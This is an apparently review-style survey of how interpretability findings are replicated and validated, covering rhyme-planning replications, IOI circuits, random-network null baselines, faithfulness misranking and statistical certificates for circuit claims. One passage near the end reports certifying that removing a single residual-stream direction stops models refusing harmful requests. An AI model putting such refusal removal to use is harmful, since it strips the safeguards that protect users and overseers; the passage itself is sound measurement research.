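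These tests all used transcoder features, so they could have failed because Jacopin steered with the wrong ones. He therefore ran one test without a transcoder. He wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. He then copied the residual stream at the newline from one poem into the other at every layer and let the model write the fourth line.

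With the patch, 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected a switch in about 1.4% of lines, or 18 lines. Without the patch, 357 lines ended in the poem's own rhyme, so the model rhymed often enough for a substantial effect to show.

However, the patch left the rest of the poem unchanged, so the model could still look back at the original last word of the third line, even if the newline also carried a plan for the rhyme. As with heads A and B, changing one source may have no effect when another is available. The result is good evidence that the newline does not control the rhyme by itself, but weaker evidence that it contains no plan. It also comes only from Gemma 2 2B, because the Llama model seldom rhymed on these prompts.

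### Details that a second party had to guess

Because the original paper gives no steering strength, Jacopin tried eight. The best value ranged from 1 to 25 across his test cases. The choice of injected feature mattered even more. In one case, swapping a single feature changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to almost 34,000-fold. Someone who had to guess the strength or the feature could therefore miss a real effect. This is less of a concern for the newlines in Jacopin's main tests, which had no effect at any of the eight strengths.

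Jacopin also found mistakes in his own earlier work. A previous preprint described its results as a replication of the original steering experiment, although steering had worked at the last token and not at the newline. Its code had also read the model's activations at the wrong point in the network. The preprint reported three active rhyme features in Gemma, but all three were exactly zero once he corrected the code. Checking the effects of steering had not exposed the coding error, and he found it only when he checked whether the transcoder reproduced the MLP outputs it was supposed to imitate.

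Another discrepancy arose when a change in the software that runs the model moved one of the main probabilities from 0.777 to 0.687, with identical weights. Two parties who agreed on a tolerance of 0.05 would have failed to reproduce this number even if they had made the same analytic choices.

### Other evidence about rhyme planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report reproducing rhyme planning in Qwen3 models, also with cross-layer transcoders. They argue that planning strengthens with model size, up to 14 billion parameters, and their smallest models gave the weakest signal. This could explain why Jacopin found nothing at the newline, since his largest model has 2.6 billion parameters. The replication is not fully independent, because Ameisen was also an author of the original paper.

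Jacopin's own comparison within the Qwen3 family showed the opposite pattern, with larger effects at 0.6 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion. But these effects were all too small to change the text, so they provide little evidence about planning.

Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, studied rhyming in 23 models without transcoders, steering each model along the average difference between two sets of activations. Jacopin repeated their procedure on three models. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering reduced the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30%, as in the original. In Gemma 2 2B, it increased the share by up to 20 percentage points. The vectors' lengths varied widely between models, so the same multiplier steered some much more strongly than others, but steering still increased rhyming in Gemma after he adjusted for this. The procedure can change how often a model rhymes, but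 it does not control which word the model chooses.

Jacopin reproduced the original finding of a causal effect at a single position, but not its location, its mechanism or anything close to the 70% figure. His results do not refute the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and he does not say that they do. The smaller models may not plan, or may plan in a way his tests could not detect. Because activation patching needs no transcoder, researchers could repeat his last test on larger open models and look for the size at which the newline starts to have a causal effect.

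### Later tests of the IOI circuit

GPT-2 small is public, so outsiders could test the original IOI claim directly. Miller's team had already shown that the circuit's 87% score depends heavily on the type of ablation and the method of averaging over prompts.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a published circuit's output differs most from the full network's. They found that the IOI circuit and the circuit for documenting Python functions can both fail to match the network, even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. The score of 87% is an average, so it is consistent with these failures.

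Findings about the roles of individual attention heads have held up better, since Franco's team again found a Name Mover Head active in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Findings about which components are connected have been the least reproducible, because the circuits Chen's team found shared few edges.

Later work has therefore confirmed part of the mechanism, but the faithfulness score holds only under tests similar to the original. None of these teams repeated the original search by hand, so their work does not show whether a second analyst would sort the heads into the same seven classes.

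### Organised replication

Lan and colleagues point out that many checks of published work never become papers. Researchers share failed replications and small corrections in forums, chat servers and private messages, where others may not find them. They propose a shared platform where anyone could add such results to a published claim at any time. They also mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place, and ARBOR, a project from David Bau's lab that lets researchers post questions and partial results about reasoning models.

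Conferences can also encourage this work. Jacopin submitted an earlier version of his study to a special track on reproducibility at BlackboxNLP 2026, a workshop on interpreting language models. He had tested whole-line writing with one prompt and 20 lines per condition, and concluded that the models improvise their rhymes. The reviewers asked what size of effect such a small test could detect. When he repeated the test on a larger scale, one of his earlier results disappeared, and he found that the injected word was moving to the start of the line. He now says only that he did not recover the planning mechanism.

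Jacopin's study also depended on transcoders that two other groups had published for open models. He checked his software against Circuit Tracer, a public tool for tracing circuits, and the top ten features matched in all 90 comparisons. Shared transcoders let several teams study the same features, but the teams' agreement could still depend on the transcoder. In Jacopin's tests, the largest increase in the target word's probability ranged from about 4-fold to 10 million-fold, and he attributes this range mainly to differences between transcoders. A team that used only one transcoder could therefore have found a very large effect or a much smaller one.

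## Whether agreement shows that a circuit is right

Two analysts who share a transcoder, a discovery method or a set of prompts can agree on a wrong circuit because the same flaw affects both of their results. Similarly, two thermometers from the same faulty batch may both read 23 degrees in a room that is at 21.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much using the same method affects agreement between circuits. They extracted circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). Both methods multiply a change in activation by a gradient, but they calculate the gradient differently. The two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model had an average component overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Two analysts' circuits could therefore overlap more if both analysts used EAP-IG on different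 tasks than if they used different methods on the same task.

### Stable circuits that fit every task

The study covered five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They then repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons.

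They call a circuit consistent if the same parts recur across examples of the task. It is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating another task's circuit does. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when the analyst ablates the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

| Parts and method | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Average specificity gap |
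|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points. With a gap of 0.7 points, ablating another task's circuit would lower addition accuracy by 59.3 points on average. The component circuits are stable but barely specific to their tasks, and an analyst who judged circuits by stability alone would prefer them to the more specific neuron circuits.

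The recurring components are still important for most tasks, since ablating them did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. But many of them seem to be important for tasks in general. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. The link from the input to the first MLP block, which was very important in the IOI and animacy circuits of Chen's and Punzo's teams, may also be general-purpose.

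Some of the overlap between tasks probably comes from EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of these blocks. A circuit with 10% of the components would contain about 23, so it would include most of the MLP blocks whatever the task. Two sets of 22 chosen at random from the 26 blocks would have an overlap of about 0.73. A fair random baseline therefore has to match the circuit's component types as well as its size, as Mahale's did.

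This preference is not necessarily a mistake. Compared with random controls, ablating the EAP-IG circuits removed an extra 56% of the models' original accuracy on average, while ablating the RelP circuits removed an extra 11%. Li and Subramani also point out that a network may reuse the same operations for many tasks. In that case the shared components belong in the circuit, but they cannot support a claim about how the network does any particular task.

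Addition was a partial exception. In a stricter version of the circuits, ablating the components in the addition circuit but not in its paired circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The study did not include tasks with long answers or several steps, and larger models may behave differently.

### The dead salmon

A method can also give stable results where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 regions would appear to respond by chance.

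*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper first released in December 2025, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects earlier findings in which five kinds of method gave plausible results on networks with random weights:

- feature attribution, which highlights the parts of an input that influenced the output;
- probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a property from the network's activations;
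- sparse autoencoders;
- circuit discovery;
- causal abstraction, as in the random Pythia models that Sutter's team tested.

The paper includes a small demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after randomising all of its weights. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's accuracy is harder to explain away because a random network still passes on information about the words in a sentence. A second analyst would probably get a similar probe accuracy, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

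The paper separates four problems that can make an explanation unreliable. The estimate may be noisy, every available explanation may fit badly, several may fit equally well, or the analyst may have measured something other than what the claim is about. Agreement between analysts is mainly evidence that the estimate is not noisy.

### Comparing a network with randomised copies

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies with the same architecture. The analyst chooses a score $T$, such as the accuracy of a probe or the faithfulness of a circuit, and calculates

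$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies that score at least } T}{B+1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy scores as well as the trained network, $p$ rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result no longer passes the 5% threshold.

The team applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomised copies of BERT for each. Sentiment probes did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the randomised copies in any layer. Part-of-speech probes did better on the trained model than on the copies only in the middle layers.

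The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The team randomised the layers but kept the learned token vectors. A probe on these vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and it still explained about 38% after the vectors had passed through all the random layers. Probes on the last layers of the trained model explained clearly more, so the model adds some information about location. But an analyst who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with much of the information that was already in the token vectors.

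Null baselines differ in what they test. Randomising one block tests whether a result depends on what that block learned, while a partially trained copy can show whether the result appears before the network can do the task. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find a pattern in any set of labels. Jacopin's random features served a similar purpose in the rhyme study.

These experiments used probes, and the test is harder to apply to circuits. A GPT-2 with random weights has no real preference for the right name in an IOI prompt, so the percentage of that preference that a circuit recovers means little. If the random network gives almost the same output for every prompt, nearly any circuit will also do well on a score that compares whole output distributions. An unrelated task in the trained network may be a more demanding baseline, and many of Li and Subramani's component circuits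 would have failed it.

### Passing a null test is not enough

The paper on dead salmons itself calls beating randomised networks a low bar. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, an October 2026 preprint, tests how much can be concluded from a result that clears that bar.

Its simplest example comes from physics. Researchers often summarise a complicated system with a few variables and check whether these variables predict their own future. A summary that is always zero passes this check perfectly, although it contains no information about the system. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and any two analysts who used it would agree exactly. It failed in every case once the team also required it to preserve measurements they had chosen in advance.

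The team then trained SAEs on four layers of two Pythia models. They labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. This rule rejected the labels for all 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features.

To test the labels that passed, the team ablated the 150 most strongly enriched features in each layer and measured the loss on new text. A label was supported if predictions got worse, and significantly more so where the labelled token came next than elsewhere. Of the 405 features that the team could compare with equally active controls, 45% had supported labels, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The labels are therefore informative, but more than half failed this direct test of their meaning. Some of those may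 still be right, because ablation can miss a real effect when another feature compensates.

### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can also check a method on a network whose circuit is known in advance, such as the Tracr models that Miller's team studied. But the weights of Tracr models look unlike those of a trained network. For InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test models, researchers therefore trained new transformers to perform the same computations in the same components, with more natural weights.

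In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used such models to train a neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit. They tried to add 30 models to the collection, but only eight passed their check on the finished model. On 16 held-out cases, their method had a median AUROC of 0.946. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit.

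A method with a high AUROC can still misidentify many of a circuit's edges. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edges belong to the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.946, a circuit edge ranks, on average, below 5.4% of the 980 irrelevant edges, or about 53. An analyst who kept only the top 20 edges could miss much of the circuit.

Known circuits are most useful for finding faults in a method. If a pipeline repeatedly misses edges in a constructed model, analysts have good reason to distrust it elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence that the pipeline will work elsewhere, because a trained language model may compute in ways that the test models do not. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, and they limit their conclusions to the constructed models.

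### When the better score belongs to the worse circuit

Analysts usually choose between circuits by their faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, an October 2026 preprint, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the more faithful circuit is the better one. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with previously published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, acronyms and Python docstrings.

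They took the known or published circuit as a reference and built alternative circuits of the same size by replacing anywhere from one to 75% of its components. They also ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a switch for each edge, using 30 seeds per task and fixing the circuits at the reference's size.

For each circuit, the team measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the network's. They used 100 other prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the network's answer or, for Greater-Than, a correct one. In this second test, they always replaced ablated activations with values from other prompts. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness does worse on the second test.

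The table shows how often this happened when the team compared circuits found by the same discovery method. The columns give the ablation used to measure faithfulness.

| Models | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained language models | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| InterpBench models | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

A wrong choice often made little difference. With values from other prompts, the loss in the pretrained models averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points, depending on the discovery method. One point is a single prompt out of 100, so sampling error could account for many of these reversals.

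Some losses under zero ablation were much larger. Among the edited Greater-Than circuits, 53% of pairs were misranked, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But the second test never sets activations to zero, so part of this loss may reflect the disagreement between types of ablation that Miller's team described. The loss alone does not show which type is right.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to ablation, because the components that remain in the circuit receive inputs they would never receive in normal use. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the normal activations on some of the edges outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one such restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring edges into about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

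This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the problem. However, the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it would help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. The restored activations can also supply information that the circuit would not have computed.

The study does not directly measure how often a wrong mechanism scores higher on faithfulness than the right one, because the second test also measures only behaviour. This matters because on nine of the ten InterpBench models, EAP-IG circuits matched the network's answers more often on average than the known circuit did, and on the tenth they tied. The circuits may still share the essential edges. In one model, the team had to keep every outgoing edge of the known circuit's components to reproduce the computation, which increased the circuit from 30 listed edges to 587.

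### Why results may not carry over to language models

Misranking was about twice as common in the pretrained models as in the InterpBench models when the team used values from other prompts. The tasks and circuits also differed, so the difference can't be attributed to the type of model alone, but an error rate measured on constructed models is not a safe estimate for a language model.

Constructed models also come with one official circuit. A benchmark can therefore penalise a method for finding a different circuit that works equally well, or may not show how the method behaves when a network has redundant heads like A and B. The circuit that counts as correct can also depend on the ablation, as it did for the Tracr edge that carried only token positions. A method trained on constructed circuits, like that of Tan and colleagues, might learn regularities that come from how people built the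 models.

The published circuits of language models avoid some of these problems, but nobody knows whether they are correct. In Geng's tests, the IOI circuit gave the same answer as the full network 99% of the time, but the circuit for documenting Python functions did so only 34% of the time. A method that failed to recover the Python circuit might therefore have found a better one.

### Checks a replication needs besides agreement

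If a second analyst recovers a published 200-edge IOI circuit within the agreed tolerance, four further checks would show whether the agreement has an explanation other than the circuit being right.

1. **Change what the two analyses share.** If both analysts used EAP-IG, one of them should repeat the search with a method that scores components differently. Edges that survive the change are less likely to be a product of EAP-IG. If few survive, the analysts should test both circuits on the same new prompts before deciding that either is wrong.
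2. **Search where the circuit should not appear.** The analyst runs the same pipeline on an unrelated task, and on randomised copies of the network if a meaningful score is available. She also ablates the unrelated task's circuit and measures the damage to IOI. If it is as large as the damage from ablating the IOI circuit, the finding reveals little about IOI.
3. **Predict an intervention that the search did not use.** The paper on dead salmons works through an example equivalent to heads A and B. The analyst takes a prompt that lacks the name and sets head A to the value it has when it finds the name. The network now outputs the name, but a circuit that contains only B predicts no change. The same test on B rules out the circuit that contains only A, so only the circuit with both heads passes.
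4. **Try the pipeline on a model with a known circuit.** A clear failure there would make the IOI result doubtful, even if both analysts agree on it.

The intervention test is the most direct check on the mechanism, and for heads A and B it needs only one intervention per head. In a large network, however, redundant routes may become active only on certain prompts, and the analyst does not know beforehand which interventions would separate them. Passing the test therefore supports the circuit but does not show that it is the only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists common overclaims, including announcing "the" circuit without testing alternatives.

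## What a guarantee with a stated error can cover

An auditor who cannot repeat a whole analysis might still rely on a circuit claim that comes with a guarantee, such as at most a 5% chance that the procedure would accept a false claim. Researchers have produced guarantees for three kinds of claim: that a few attention heads control an answer, that a circuit would stay the same after small edits to the prompts used to find it, and that a circuit answers correctly on every prompt in a list. All three are narrower than the claim to have found the circuit for a task.

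### Hypothesis tests on published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. The three strictest tests check whether the circuit and the full network outperform each other equally often, whether the network's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its original performance, and whether the circuit has no unnecessary edges. Two circuits in compiled Tracr models behaved as expected. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests, and the team could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. Yet both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network.

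Failing either of the first two tests is informative, but passing comes with no stated error rate. The equivalence test, for example, assumes that the circuit and the full network perform equally well until the data show otherwise. With the settings Shi and colleagues used, a circuit that beats the network on 8 of 10 prompts passes, while one that beats it on 800 of 1,000 fails. A circuit can therefore pass because the analyst collected too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. To give an auditor a guarantee, a test has to treat the claim as false until the evidence is strong enough.

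### How many heads it takes to switch an answer

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on what finite experiments can establish about a network, builds such a guarantee on interchange interventions. For IOI, it uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. The base prompt might end "John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", and the donor prompt "Mary gave a drink to", where it is "John". The analyst runs the network on the base prompt but replaces the last-token outputs of a chosen set of heads, $S$, with their last-token outputs from the donor prompt. The intervention succeeds if the network now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

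The success rate $\mu_S$ is the probability of success on a random pair of prompts. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$M_\tau=\min\{|S| : \mu_S>\tau\}.$$

This is a weaker kind of sufficiency than faithfulness, because the rest of the network keeps running normally. In GPT-2 small, three heads are enough to switch the answer at $\tau=0.9$. All three are S-Inhibition Heads from the original 26-head IOI circuit, where they steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. They can redirect the computation but could not perform the task if everything else were ablated.

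The team compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture from another project, which differ from one another only in random seed. It took the 14 most influential heads in each model and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. The last column gives the median number of interventions, across 1,000 simulated audits with $\alpha=0.05$, needed to certify the size at $\tau=0.9$ as an upper limit.

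| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair | Best three | Size at τ = 0.9 | Size at τ = 0.95 | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 656 |

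Almost equally accurate models therefore need two or three heads at $\tau=0.9$. The size also depends on the threshold, which is a convention. Raising $\tau$ from 0.90 to 0.91 would change the size in three of the six models, so two analysts who report different sizes may only have used different thresholds.

### The minimum cost of a certificate

A certificate at error level $\alpha$ is a rule that asserts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs. Its cost depends on how easily an experiment can distinguish the real network from one in which the claim is false. He and colleagues measure this with the information distance $D^*$:

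$$D^*=\max_w\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the real network, $\theta'$ is any network that would make the claim false, and $P^a$ is the distribution of results from intervention $a$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average evidence that one result gives against the alternative $\theta'$. The weight $w_a$ is the share of interventions that are of type $a$. $D^*$ is the average evidence per intervention against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the analyst uses the best mix of interventions.

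For the claim that some set of at most $k$ heads exceeds $\tau$, the hardest alternative is a network whose best set succeeds at a rate of exactly $\tau$. If the best set in the real network succeeds at rate $\mu>\tau$, the distance is

$$D^*=\mu\log\frac{\mu}{\tau}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}.$$

The team proves that any certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least

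$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions on average. Roughly, the evidence has to make the result $1/\alpha$ times as likely under the real network as under the alternative. With $\alpha=0.05$, that factor is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. If each intervention contributes 0.01 on average, the analyst needs about 300.

A set with a success rate of 0.94 has almost exactly this $D^*$ at $\tau=0.9$. Halving the gap between the success rate $\mu$ and the threshold $\tau$ roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, because $D^*$ is close to $(\mu-\tau)^2/[2\tau(1-\tau)]$ when the gap is small. The table compares the bound with the median number of samples a real certificate took in a small recurrent network that tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of ones.

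| Success rate of the best set | Gap to τ = 0.9 | Minimum average cost | Median cost of a real certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.04 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 0.92 | 0.02 | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.905 | 0.005 | 21,200 | 83,700 |

The real certificate requires more than the minimum because the analyst does not know beforehand which set works or how well. Across the team's circuit experiments, it required 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

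This is why GPT-2 small needed so many interventions in the comparison of the six models. Its best set of three heads has a success rate of 0.905, only just above the threshold. At $\tau=0.8$, the same set would need a minimum of about 73 interventions instead of 21,000, and the circuit size would still be three. An analyst who can choose the threshold before the audit should therefore keep it well away from the estimated success rate. Otherwise, two honest auditors with the same limit on interventions could easily reach different outcomes, with one certifying the claim and the other reaching the limit first.

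When $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data is enough. Suppose an analyst wants to certify that head A can supply the name, but may ablate only one head at a time. Each ablation leaves the logit difference at 3 because B takes over. A network where A is idle and B has a different backup, head C, would give the same results. More runs of the same experiment would not distinguish the two networks, but ablating A and B together would. Identifiability can therefore depend on which interventions the analyst allows.

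### How the evidence accumulates

For a single set of heads, the analyst can keep a running score that starts at 1. If she compares a success rate of 0.95 with the threshold of 0.9, each success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. When the true rate is 0.9 or lower, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst can check the score after every intervention and stop as soon as it reaches 20, which takes 56 successes if there are no failures. The team's certificate combines several rates like 0.95 because the true rate is unknown.

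The certificate covers many candidate sets by averaging their scores. There are 470 sets of at most three heads among the 14 in GPT-2 small. If evidence accumulates in only one set's score, that score must reach about 9,400 instead of 20. Because scores grow by multiplication, this requires only about three times as much evidence. Certification in the six models took 5 to 143 times as many interventions when the team multiplied the evidence from all candidates instead of averaging it.

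Researchers usually estimate each set's success rate on a batch of prompts and report any set that exceeds the threshold. With many candidate sets, at least one is likely to exceed it by chance. In the six models, this method produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificate produced none of these false claims in 3,600 simulated audits.

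### Audits with a predicted cost

The team then tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on IOI, naming a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions. The tests covered 16 combinations of model and task. For each combination, a search proposed small sets of heads and a pilot study estimated their success rates. The team then registered its claims, the candidate sets and the predicted costs before the first live intervention. Each live intervention used a newly drawn pair of prompts.

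The team registered 224 claims, skipped one because its predicted number of live interventions exceeded the budget, and audited the other 223. It certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell inside the registered 80% prediction interval for 89% of the certified claims, so an auditor could agree on a budget in advance with reasonable confidence.

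The team registered a claim only if the best set in the pilot exceeded the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points. Most of the claims were therefore likely to be true from the start, so the high success rate does not mean that 99% of circuit claims are true. The three claims that failed may still be true, since an audit can end without enough evidence either way. The 5% error level applies to each claim separately, so if all 223 claims had been false, the guarantee would still have allowed about 11 certificates on average. The team checked every certified set on a separate sample of prompts, and all of them cleared their thresholds.

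The same method worked for a claim about refusals. Earlier research found that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in its residual stream. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, 120 to 200 live queries were enough to certify that removing some direction stops refusals on more than 90% of these requests. The team counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so a model that avoided these phrases but gave no useful answer would count as complying.

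### "Some set" does not mean "this set"

One working set of heads is enough to certify that at most three heads suffice, so the certificate does not show that the set is unique. In one configuration of the recurrent network, three different sets of hidden units exceeded the threshold. Two analysts could validly certify the same claim with different sets, which might share no units.

In each of the six GPT-2 models, the smallest sufficient set happened to be unique among the sets the team searched. Each of the five seed models had only one sufficient pair among all 10,296 pairs of heads. For GPT-2 small, the team checked all 364 groups of three within the pool of 14 heads. The whole network has 487,344 groups of three, so another sufficient group could include heads outside the pool.

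To certify a set as unique, an analyst would have to rule out every other set of the same size. The team did something similar when it certified that no smaller set would suffice. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. The analyst does not need a stricter error level for each set, because if the claim is false, at least one set exceeds the threshold, and the procedure could certify the claim only by ruling out that particular set by mistake.

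All 118 claims of this kind passed. In six of the 16 combinations, the upper and lower limits on circuit size were equal, which gave the exact size. For recalling capitals, the circuit had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

The certificate covers only variation in the random draw of prompt pairs. The network, the prompt templates, the type of intervention, the threshold and the choice of attention heads at the last token as units all stay fixed. The templates matter because the success rate is an average. The GPT-2 experiments used 12 templates for IOI. If each were equally common, a set of heads that always worked on 11 of them and never on the twelfth would have a success rate of 92% and pass at $\tau=0.9$.

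A third party with the same network and prompt generator could draw new pairs and rerun the certificate on the named set. It could also run its own search and certify a different set of the same size. All the models are public, and He and colleagues say they will release their code in a public repository when the paper is published.

### Circuits that survive edits to the dataset

*Certified Circuits*, which appeared in February 2026 and later at ICML, provides a guarantee about the search itself. The method wraps around an existing discovery algorithm such as EAP-IG:

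1. Delete each example from the discovery dataset with a fixed probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the examples that remain, and record which components or edges it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the algorithm selects each one.
4. Keep an edge if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold $v$, exclude it if the share against it is reliably above $v$, and otherwise abstain.

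The finished circuit contains only the edges that pass, so abstaining also leaves an edge out. The guarantee holds for up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-v)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

With the default settings for image models, $p=0.6$ and $v=0.95$, the radius is one edit. For example, if someone adds one unusual prompt, the method deletes it in 60% of the runs, and in those runs the algorithm sees the same data as before. The new prompt can therefore change at most 40% of the votes, so an edge that had 95% of the votes keeps at least 55%, which is still a majority.

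The paper also states that the certified circuit itself stays the same, but this stronger result does not follow from the formula. Suppose the algorithm drops an edge whenever the unusual prompt is present, so that the edge gets 100% of the votes without the prompt and 60% with it. The edge keeps its majority but falls below the 95% threshold, so a second analyst who reruns the whole procedure with the prompt would abstain and leave the edge out. After one edit, the guarantee covers only the majority vote on each edge that passed, so two analysts who want to use it should compare those votes.

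A larger radius requires deleting more examples. At $v=0.95$, deleting 90% of the examples gives a radius of five, and deleting 99% gives a radius of 59, the largest the paper reports. Each run of the discovery algorithm then has very little data, so the original dataset has to be large.

Even a radius of 59 covers only edits to a shared dataset. It would cover a colleague removing some outliers or adding a few dozen prompts. An independent analyst who writes 100 new prompts replaces the entire dataset, which takes 100 edits and exceeds the radius. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed discovery algorithm, settings and network, so it would not apply if the second analyst used ACDC instead of EAP-IG. Mahale's modal-share rule covers such changes, but it measures agreement among a chosen set of specifications and does not control the chance of accepting a false claim.

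The experiments provide some evidence that stable edges are also useful. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit matched EAP-IG's best accuracy with 13% of the network's edges, while EAP-IG needed 30%. When the team repeated the search on altered image datasets, certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones. But an algorithm that returned the same 200 edges for every dataset would also pass a test of stability, and so might the general-purpose MLP blocks in Li and Subramani's study.

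Because the code is public, a third party with the dataset and settings can check this kind of certificate by repeating the random deletions and counting the votes. The team reports that 1,000 runs take about 2.4 times as long as one because the program reuses most of the calculations.

### Proving a claim for every prompt on a list

There is no sampling error if a program checks every case. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, July 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions or proves that none exist. The analyst uses it to search for an input on which the circuit disagrees with a simple reference program. Any input it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the circuit and the reference program agree on every input in the declared domain.

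The main example is a circuit that closes a quotation with a single or double mark, whichever matches the opening one. The domain is a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half of each type. Somani verified four properties:

- The circuit chooses the right mark on every prompt.
- Changes to the text that should not matter do not affect the choice.
- Deleting any one of the circuit's three edges changes the choice on 640 prompts.
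- The choice stays the same if every coordinate of the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01.

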